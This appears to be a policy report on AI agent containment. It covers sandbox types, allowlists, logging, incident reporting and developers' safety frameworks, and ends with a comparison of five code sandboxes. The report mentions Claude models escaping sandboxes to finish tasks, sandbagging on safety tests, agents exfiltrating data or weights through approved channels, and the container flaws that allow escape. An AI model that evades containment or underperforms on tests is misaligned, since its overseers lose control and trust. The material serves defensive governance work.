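# Standards for isolating AI agents: which capabilities require which containment, incident reporting and log retention

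## What isolation, incident reporting and log retention are meant to do

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and call other software, sometimes for hours without a person approving each step. The companies that build and run agents therefore place them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and other systems an agent can reach. They also log what the agent does there, and some laws now require developers to report the worst failures to a government.

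As of December 2026, no settled standard specifies how strong the isolation must be for a model of a given ability, which failures a company must report and to whom, or how long it must keep the logs. A series of containment failures between May and October 2026 made this gap obvious.

### A coding agent that may install packages

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program around the model, called the runtime, runs this loop. When a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, for example, the runtime sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a command to install a missing package. The runtime carries out the command, adds the result to a list of messages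 and sends the list back to the model, which returns the next call. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a step limit. The saved list of messages is the transcript, a record of one agent run that includes the agent's actions and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

An agent with no network connection could not download packages, the ready-made code that programmers get from public registries, so much ordinary work would stall. Open internet access has other risks. In *Agent internet access*, its guide to network settings for the coding agent Codex, OpenAI warns of hidden instructions in web pages, leaked code and malware. The usual compromise is an allowlist, which blocks all internet addresses except approved ones.

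Companies set this compromise differently. Anthropic runs each cloud session of its agent Claude Code in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists None, Trusted, Custom and Full as the four levels of network access. The default, Trusted, allows access to package registries, the code-hosting site GitHub and some cloud toolkits. OpenAI's default is stricter and turns access off once setup ends, though customers can allow a preset list of "common dependencies". GitHub's agent also starts with an allowlist that includes package repositories, but GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* warns that the firewall covers only some processes and is not a comprehensive security solution. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, the customer picks the access level for each environment, and the choice does not depend on the model's ability.

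A network rule enforced outside the model holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the enforcing software works, while an instruction in the prompt not to browse only makes browsing less likely. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core program that controls what a user can access.

Even a rule that works can allow more than its author intended. An outsider disclosed to Anthropic that files could leave Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, through an address on the allowlist. The filter had checked the destination, which was approved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capability. Permission to install packages therefore lets the coding agent do whatever the approved servers accept.

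An alternative to isolation is to have a person approve each action. When Anthropic tried this, it found that users approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut the requests by 84%, because the agent could mostly work without interruption inside it. Isolation alone does not provide monitoring. Containment is broader and combines isolation with limited permissions, monitoring and the means to stop the agent.

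### Theft of a model and actions by a model

Discussions of AI security often treat two dangers as one. The first is that outsiders steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's safeguards. The second is that the model itself, working as an agent, acts beyond the limits its operator set.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also separates the two. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), lists unauthorized access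 to weights and loss of control of a model as separate reportable events.

Protecting a model's weights from theft and preventing an agent from doing damage require different defences. A coding agent with a valid password can delete a customer's database even if the weights are secure, and a sandbox won't stop an employee from selling the weights. An agent can also do damage without anyone intending harm. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a user's task. Its engineers add that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. This is a reason to tighten isolation as models become more capable, even if they behave better on most tests.

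These dangers can overlap. An agent could copy its own weights to an outside machine, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to pay particular attention to channels that would allow this. An outsider could also steer someone else's agent by planting instructions in a web page. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so such an attack does not in itself count as a control incident, but the same sandbox has to limit the damage.

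### Why internal use matters as much as release

Product regulation usually imposes duties when something reaches the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this fits AI developers badly. Staff often work with versions of a model that lack the refusals and filters of the public product. Those versions may be able to access the company's own code and launch training runs, which no outside customer's version could do. Internal use also produces no user complaints, independent tests or press coverage unless the company chooses to disclose something. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

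*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) assumed that the most advanced systems would run first inside the companies that build them, and by late 2026 they did. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Unreleased models were also behind the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Holding a model back prevents misuse by the public, but the model could still be stolen or cause harm through its own actions.

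Kwon and Casper count a system as internally deployed only once it is doing useful work for the company. That definition is too narrow for isolation, because an agent in training or testing already acts on real computers. "Internal use" here therefore includes training and testing. Outsiders learn little about internal use. SB 53 requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. However, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that existing rules don't specify what information disclosures about internal use should contain.

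### How isolation, logs and reports depend on one another

If the coding agent reaches a server that its allowlist should have blocked, one part of the isolation has failed, and the damage depends on what else the operator kept out of the agent's reach. For example, the agent cannot leak the company's passwords if they were never in the sandbox.

Whether anyone finds out what an agent did depends on the logs. Anthropic's cloud environment keeps an audit trail of the host names that a session requested. Such a trail can show that the agent contacted a server, but showing what it sent requires the transcript or a fuller network record. Logs also have to be kept for longer than the detection lag, the time between an event and its recognition by people able to act on it. If an operator deletes transcripts after 30 days and the owner of the server complains after 60, nobody can reconstruct the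 run. Finally, logs need protection from tampering, because an agent can reach a log stored inside its own sandbox.

Stronger isolation can make logging harder. Business customers of Claude Cowork found that the virtual machine around the agent prevented their own security software from inspecting what happened inside. Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

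Companies use incident reports to tell outsiders what their logs reveal. In its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished three activities. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage in real time. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority within a set period, and usually runs one way, from company to government. Information sharing is the continuing exchange through which developers, researchers and governments learn from one another. Other developers therefore learn from a report to a regulator only if someone passes on its lessons. The Forum also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty.

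Poor logs weaken reporting by delaying the discovery of breaches. The reporting deadline is often counted from discovery, so a company that notices a breach three months late can still report it on time.

NIST, NSA and CISA organize their advice into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They say that after a failure, operators should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Operators need the evidence collected during the response to make that check.

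### Who is involved, and what binds them

In the coding example at least six parties have a part, and each sees a different slice of the events.

| Party | Part in the example | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model; often also writes the runtime and the default allowlist | Transcripts, model reasoning, training records |
| Outside evaluator | Tests the model, on its own machines or the developer's | Its own test logs, plus what the developer shares |
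| Cloud host | Supplies the computers and the network | Traffic and machine use, seldom the task behind them |
| Affected third party | Owns a system that the agent reached | Its own server logs |
| Standards body | Writes requirements for sandboxes and logs | Published reports and what its members contribute |
| Regulator | Receives reports and enforces the law | What the law compels others to hand over |

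One organisation can fill several of these roles. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives Microsoft as an example of a company that both produces AI systems and provides them to others, and finds little practical guidance on where one party's responsibility stops when a product combines parts from many suppliers. The November 2026 bulletin NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term these US documents use for AI.)

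Guidelines, standards and laws bind these parties to different degrees. Developers can ignore a voluntary guideline, such as the agencies' ten key practices, without penalty. A technical standard states requirements that someone can check, but it binds only those who adopt it, unless a law or contract demands it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI. A law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and carries penalties. An audit examines whether an organisation did what a rule or its own policy requires. Ideally, someone independent carries it out, but its quality is limited by that of the rule or policy and the available records.

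Developers' own policies fall somewhere between guideline and law. Developers write frontier safety frameworks, which link levels of model ability to safeguards. The AI Safety Newsletter explains that SB 53 forbids large developers from lying about their compliance with their frameworks, so a framework gains some legal weight once published.

### Three meanings of "sufficiently safe"

People who call a sandbox safe enough may mean that it is as strong as those in current use, that it keeps risk below a stated figure, or that the benefits of running the agent outweigh the remaining risk. A sandbox can meet one of these standards but not another.

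**Current practice.** European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Compliance is comparatively easy to show with a dated description of what leading companies do and a demonstration that the sandbox matches it. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that AI developers compare themselves with human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If everyone uses baselines that keep changing, total risk can rise while each step looks acceptable. Current practice may also be poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave developers' frameworks low scores on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, though it describes the criteria as an aspirational benchmark.

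One way to limit risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, is to set a maximum figure in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two precedents. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

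The evidence is much harder to get. Suppose a regulator wanted to limit a coding agent to breaching its sandbox in fewer than one session in a million. If every session independently has the same probability *p* of a breach, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, that chance drops below 5% only when *n* reaches about three million. To support the figure at 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million sessions without a breach, and logs good enough to reveal a silent breach. The developer would have to restart the count for a more capable AI model. Estimating the rate of harm from the rate of breaches would also require a model of what an escaped agent might do.

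*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that risk estimates must rest mainly on modelling and expert judgement because there is so little data from past incidents, and that a strict limit on risk tempts companies to produce low estimates. It recommends that the estimates inform decisions without determining them, and that companies and regulators collect data on near misses. The failures of 2026 have since added cases, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is available only from the logs.

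**Benefits against remaining risk.** This test requires estimates of the remaining risk, the benefit, and the cost of further safeguards. Anthropic reasons this way about its own agents. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier, because it judges that it would now lose more by withholding that access. But in April 2026 it judged the possible damage from its model Claude Mythos Preview too great for release. The test is weaker when a developer does the weighing, because the developer gets much of the benefit while part of the harm may fall on a third party that never agreed to the risk.

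British safety regulation sets a limit above which a risk is unacceptable. Below that limit, the operator must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes this principle for AI because, if existential catastrophe counts as infinitely severe, multiplying probability by severity gives an infinite risk for even a tiny chance of it. The principle may not avoid this problem unless someone puts a finite bound on the harm, since an infinite harm would also justify every further safeguard, whatever its cost.

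In practice, AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds as a substitute for all three. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stricter requirements begin. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts this substitute because ability is easier to measure than risk. But two equally capable models pose very different risks if one runs in a sealed sandbox and the other holds the company's passwords. A threshold shows when to tighten isolation, but whoever sets the threshold also has to state which meaning of "sufficiently safe" they intend, because that determines how far to tighten it.

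## Graded safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic introduced graded safety levels for AI in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It modelled the levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks.

### The biosafety model

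The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define four biosafety levels in their manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, first published in 1984. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for moderately hazardous organisms, such as *Salmonella*. Staff need training, access is limited, and any work likely to produce droplets must be done in a ventilated cabinet. At level 3, which covers work with the tuberculosis bacterium, air flows inward through the laboratory and staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola. Staff wear suits with their own air supply, or work through sealed cabinets, in a zone cut off from the rest of the building.

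The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. Technicians can test blood samples for HIV at level 2, but a facility that grows the virus in large, concentrated volumes needs level 3. In AI, the model corresponds to the organism, and the work is what the model does as an agent with particular tools, passwords and network access. Developers copied the practice of setting levels by organism when they graded their models, but until 2026 they mostly left out the work.

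Laboratories can apply the scheme because biologists know a good deal about the organisms, including how they spread and whether a vaccine exists. These properties usually change slowly, so a laboratory can look up the recommended level before an experiment starts. The manual also draws on decades of accidents, and inspection and licensing help enforce it for the most dangerous organisms. The microbiologist Robert Pike's 1976 survey collected 3,921 laboratory infections, fewer than a fifth of which resulted from a known accident. Unnoticed airborne droplets plausibly caused many of the others, which helps explain why the higher levels include such extensive requirements for controlling air.

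AI developers had neither advantage in 2023. A company learns what a model can do by testing it, and that can change when the model gets better tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on ability. A model may also do worse in a safety test than in real use, a problem called sandbagging. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. It calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises policymakers to allow for changing the metric as well as the threshold value.

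*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts AI with industries such as aviation, which improved step by step after failures. AI developers may not get that chance if the first serious failure is irreversible. This is a good argument about the worst harms, but it applies less to minor sandbox escapes, which operators can usually survive and study. A systematic record of those escapes could do for AI what Pike's survey did for laboratories.

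### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems too weak to pose a catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

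In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to mean a set of safeguards and no longer a class of models. From then until early 2026 the procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic sets a capability threshold. One example is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, in making and using a chemical or biological weapon.
2. Staff test new models against the threshold. A full assessment is due after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training), or after six months of improvements made since the original training. Staff must make a positive case that the model is still far enough below the threshold.
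3. If they cannot make that case, Anthropic has to upgrade its safeguards. The ASL-3 Security Standard protects the weights from theft, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard guards against misuse. A threshold can trigger either or both.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The board receives the reports behind the decision.

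Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

The testing step proved hard to carry out. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the 2023 policy required, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic then dropped the fixed margin because evaluation science could not yet support a precise figure. In February 2026 it was still ruling out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, a threshold for AI research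 ability, but it conceded that this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version turned this into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify ASL-3. Reaching this threshold, the one closest to an agent acting on its own, therefore no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.

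In May 2025, shortly before it applied ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. One of its reasons was that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on stolen weights. That is correct, and it also means that the security standard was unsuited to this danger. For AI R&D-4, the policy required a written case that identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. The case could include a sandbox, but the policy did not specify how strong it should be.

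Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3 security seem aimed mainly at preventing theft of model weights. The non-binding list of October 2024 has seventeen items, including approval by several people before anyone can access the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of offices for listening devices. Some items would also hinder an agent. For example, scanning all incoming software packages limits what a coding agent can install. But none specifies which networks an agent may reach. The list calls for central storage of security logs and for retention rules, but gives no retention period.

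### Levels at RAND, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting model weights from theft in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to resist. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The scale does not specify which models need which level.

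Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. It recommends a RAND security level for those concerning misuse and AI research, which gives outsiders a common standard for judging security. In the 2025 version, DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment, where models act against their operators, "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no acceptable level of risk for them. The safeguard it discussed was monitoring the model's reasoning.

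OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical. The April 2025 version dropped the lower two grades because they had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. The newer version tracks three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper study and then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group.

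Of all these texts, OpenAI's came closest to treating isolation as a problem in its own right. It warns that a model with High cyber ability that can work on its own for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". It therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. Examples in an appendix include restricting a model's access to the internet, passwords and files, limiting what it can carry over between sessions, and keeping a log that nobody can edit. The appendix also suggests "canary evaluations", in which testers check whether a model can get past a simpler, weaker version of the real controls. If it can't, that is some evidence that the real controls will work.

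OpenAI cautions that these examples are not a checklist, but says it "will require" the security controls in the next part of the appendix, which protect its systems and weights. For a model with High ability in AI self-improvement, the kind most likely to work as a research agent, the guidelines list only security controls. A separate clause calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model can also carry out long tasks unaided.

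### What each level required for isolation

The table sets the requirements against theft beside those for isolating an agent, as the texts stood at the end of 2025.

| Level | When it applied | Against theft of the weights | For isolating an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-2 | Default for models below the ASL-3 thresholds | Detailed measures for suppliers, offices, staff, compartments, infrastructure and operations | Nothing specific to agents |
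| Anthropic ASL-3 | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction, or AI research ability at AI R&D-4 | An outcome to achieve, with sophisticated insiders excluded | No isolation level; a written case on misalignment risks at AI R&D-4 |
| Anthropic ASL-4 | More dangerous abilities | Not defined | Not defined |
| OpenAI High | Significant increase in an existing route to severe harm | Required list, including layered defences, minimal access rights and outside audits | Examples only; some safeguard against misalignment compulsory for large-scale internal use of High cyber models |
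| OpenAI Critical | New route to severe harm | Not defined; development halts until it is | Not defined; development halts until it is |
| Google DeepMind Critical Capability Levels | Separate threshold for each type of risk | A recommended RAND level | No isolation level; monitoring of reasoning under discussion |
| RAND SL1 to SL4 | Developer's choice | Resist attackers from amateurs up to routine state operations | Nothing specific to agents |
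| RAND SL5 | Developer's choice | Resist top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks for training and research, meant to stop theft, would also confine an agent |

The right-hand column contains little detail partly because of when developers wrote these texts. Until about 2025, they could argue that a model was safe because it was not capable enough to do serious damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework states that its models' limitations had so far given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy. A company that relies on this argument has little reason to specify a sandbox. Once its models become more capable, the argument fails, and the company needs a specification when it has the least time to write one.

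Security against theft is only a partial substitute for isolating agents, because an agent working inside a company is already past many of the barriers that keep outsiders out. Defences against human insiders are a closer substitute, but Anthropic cut these back in May 2025.

### How precise the commitments were

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the commitments in the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who oversees the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

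The study uses "containment measures" more narrowly than this report does, to mean information security that prevents a model from being stolen or copying itself out. Its scores therefore reveal little about sandboxes. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, for nearly three pages of detail that named specific encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored zero. Anthropic had described its ASL-2 measures in detail under six headings but had given only high-level outcomes for ASL-3, the stricter level it had been applying to its strongest models since May.

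Anthropic's October 2024 revision replaced specific ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards so that the company could adapt as it learned more. Anthropic now calls a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". This objection has some merit, because a list written in 2023 would have missed much of what agents do in 2026. But an auditor can check whether two people approved access to the weights far more easily than whether theft is "highly unlikely". Biosafety manuals can use lists because the organisms stay much the same from one edition to the next. For AI, a compromise would be to set the required outcome in the policy and publish a dated list of current measures with each new model.

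The study's category for measures against loss of control, "assurance processes", relates more closely to isolation. These measures were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6% and a top score of 30%, for OpenAI. No company showed that its measures against theft or misuse were strong enough for its own thresholds, although Amazon got half marks on one criterion because it had verified some of its security mathematically.

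These figures measure written promises, so a company could score well with a detailed framework it ignores, or badly with strong security and a vague framework. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which received 90% for its security thresholds. The texts still matter because outsiders have little else to hold a company to, but a company can change them easily. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

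### What the frameworks say now

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

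Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. If every developer adopted the same conditions, each could wait for evidence about the others and none would have to stop first.

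The earlier promise was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

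The collective action argument is much weaker for isolation than for pauses. A developer can tighten its sandboxes without stopping training, and tighter sandboxes reduce the danger from its own agents whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's current plans partly reflect this. The measures it intends to take regardless of others include an "eyes on everything" system, which would collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

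Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It also restores the half of the biosafety design that the first policies left out, by listing "capability or usage" thresholds in its table. One threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. A model can therefore cross it without any change in its abilities if it is moved from a chat window to a job with access to the company's code. For such systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument against catastrophic sabotage, probably supported by compartments, restrictions, code review and monitoring. The policy does not rank these measures by strictness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published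 in August, has separate sections on sandboxing in training and testing and in internal use, which at least show what the company relies on.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this statement on the models it expected to build, and that the document accompanying its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The 2025 policy required stronger safeguards before Anthropic could continue past a threshold. The 2026 policy instead responds with company goals for security, logging and alignment testing, and with outside review of risk reports.

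Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy expressly allows such a pause, but requires delays only in the situations involving competitors. A pause in release does not restrict internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing it down (Amodei, 2026).

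In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The 2025 version specified no safeguards for Critical, its highest level, and only instructed OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it tightened its sandboxes and prepared another version of the framework. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have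 to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind.

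## Testing whether isolation is strong enough, up to spring 2026

A developer can isolate an agent in many ways, from limits on a single program to a machine with no network connection. Stricter barriers generally stop more attacks but let the agent do less work. By spring 2026, researchers had compared several sandboxes and tested whether agents could escape from them, but their results fell well short of showing that a given sandbox was strong enough for a given model.

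### From process limits to no network

In the lightest form of isolation, the operating system restricts which files a running program can read or change and whether it can use the network. Anthropic added such limits to Claude Code, which can run on a programmer's own computer. By default, the agent can read files and can write inside its project folder, but it cannot use the network. These limits barely slow the agent down, but it still shares a kernel with everything else on the computer and may be able to read files unrelated to its task.

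A container gives the agent its own view of files, processes and network connections. Containers start quickly, and evaluators can pack a whole test environment into one. But all containers on a host machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw may let an agent reach the host and the other containers. Google's gVisor reduces this danger by placing a second, simplified kernel between the container and the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor when its chat service, claude.ai, runs code. The files last only for the session, which limits the damage but leaves Claude without a lasting workspace there.

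A virtual machine has its own full kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. To escape, an agent normally has to defeat both the kernel inside and the hypervisor. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory. They can also make a product fragile. When Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside one, any fault at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

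Running the agent on a dedicated physical machine protects against flaws in the hypervisor and leaks between programs that share a processor, but the operator has to pay for machines that often stand idle. Removing the network connection as well stops the agent from sending data out or attacking remote systems. Staff then have to bring in every package the agent needs and check whatever comes out.

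Even a sandbox without internet access usually needs some link to the model, which runs on other servers. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps the model and the control program outside the sandbox and sends individual commands into it. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) grades isolation on three scales, for the tools an agent can use, the protection of the host and the access to networks. Three scales describe a sandbox better than one, because an agent in a virtual machine with open internet access may be well separated from its host but can still attack other people's systems.

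AISI provides containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones, and has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's AI testing centre adopt these tools. Senior staff and technical leads choose the isolation for each test, which lets them adapt it to the task. However, two evaluators testing equally capable models could reasonably choose different isolation levels.

### Services that join separate compartments

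Sandboxes that look separate often share a package store, a password system, a log collector or a proxy that relays requests to the model. Two agents that can both read from and write to one of these services can exchange information, even when they run on different machines. An agent that took control of such a service might reach every sandbox connected to it. Operators therefore need to check these services as carefully as the sandboxes.

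AISI tested how much an agent could learn about its deployment from inside a sandbox. It placed OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in one of its own sandboxes, blocked all external network access except through internal proxies to AI models, and told the agent to find out as much as it could. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Because the agent was following instructions, the experiment does not show whether it would look for this information unprompted.

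Ordinary office software can also connect compartments that are meant to be isolated. Anthropic's staff once discussed a working malicious prompt on the chat service Slack, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### What a comparison of five sandboxes measured

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for isolating code that AI agents write. They distinguish each product from its engine, the component that does the isolating. On one server, with default settings, they measured how much of the host's kernel each sandbox exposed, what code inside could learn about the host, and which extra Linux protections an operator could add. They used public records to examine the engines' known flaws, how long fixes took to reach customers,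 and the state of fuzzing, which is feeding software many malformed inputs to find bugs.

| Product | Type of isolation | Host details leaked in 28 checks | Published engine flaws in two years (possible escapes) | Updates as of May 2026 | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Small virtual machine | 0 | 2 (2) | Default engine 399 days old if self-hosted; cloud version unknown | None |
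| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 0 | 0 (0) | New engine every one to three months | None |
| arrakis | Small virtual machine | 1 | 2 (1) | Same engine for at least 471 days | Tests exist but do not run continuously |
| gVisor | Simplified kernel | 2 | 3 (0) | Current | Continuous |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 4 (4) | Current | Two tests, run by an outside service |

The type of isolation predicted some of these results. Code in Daytona's container could read details such as the serial numbers of the host's disks, while the virtual machines leaked almost nothing. Containers also depend on the host's Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws over the two years, compared with 11 for all five engines. Code inside a container can reach only some of those flaws, but the difference helps explain why evaluators prefer virtual machines for dangerous tests.

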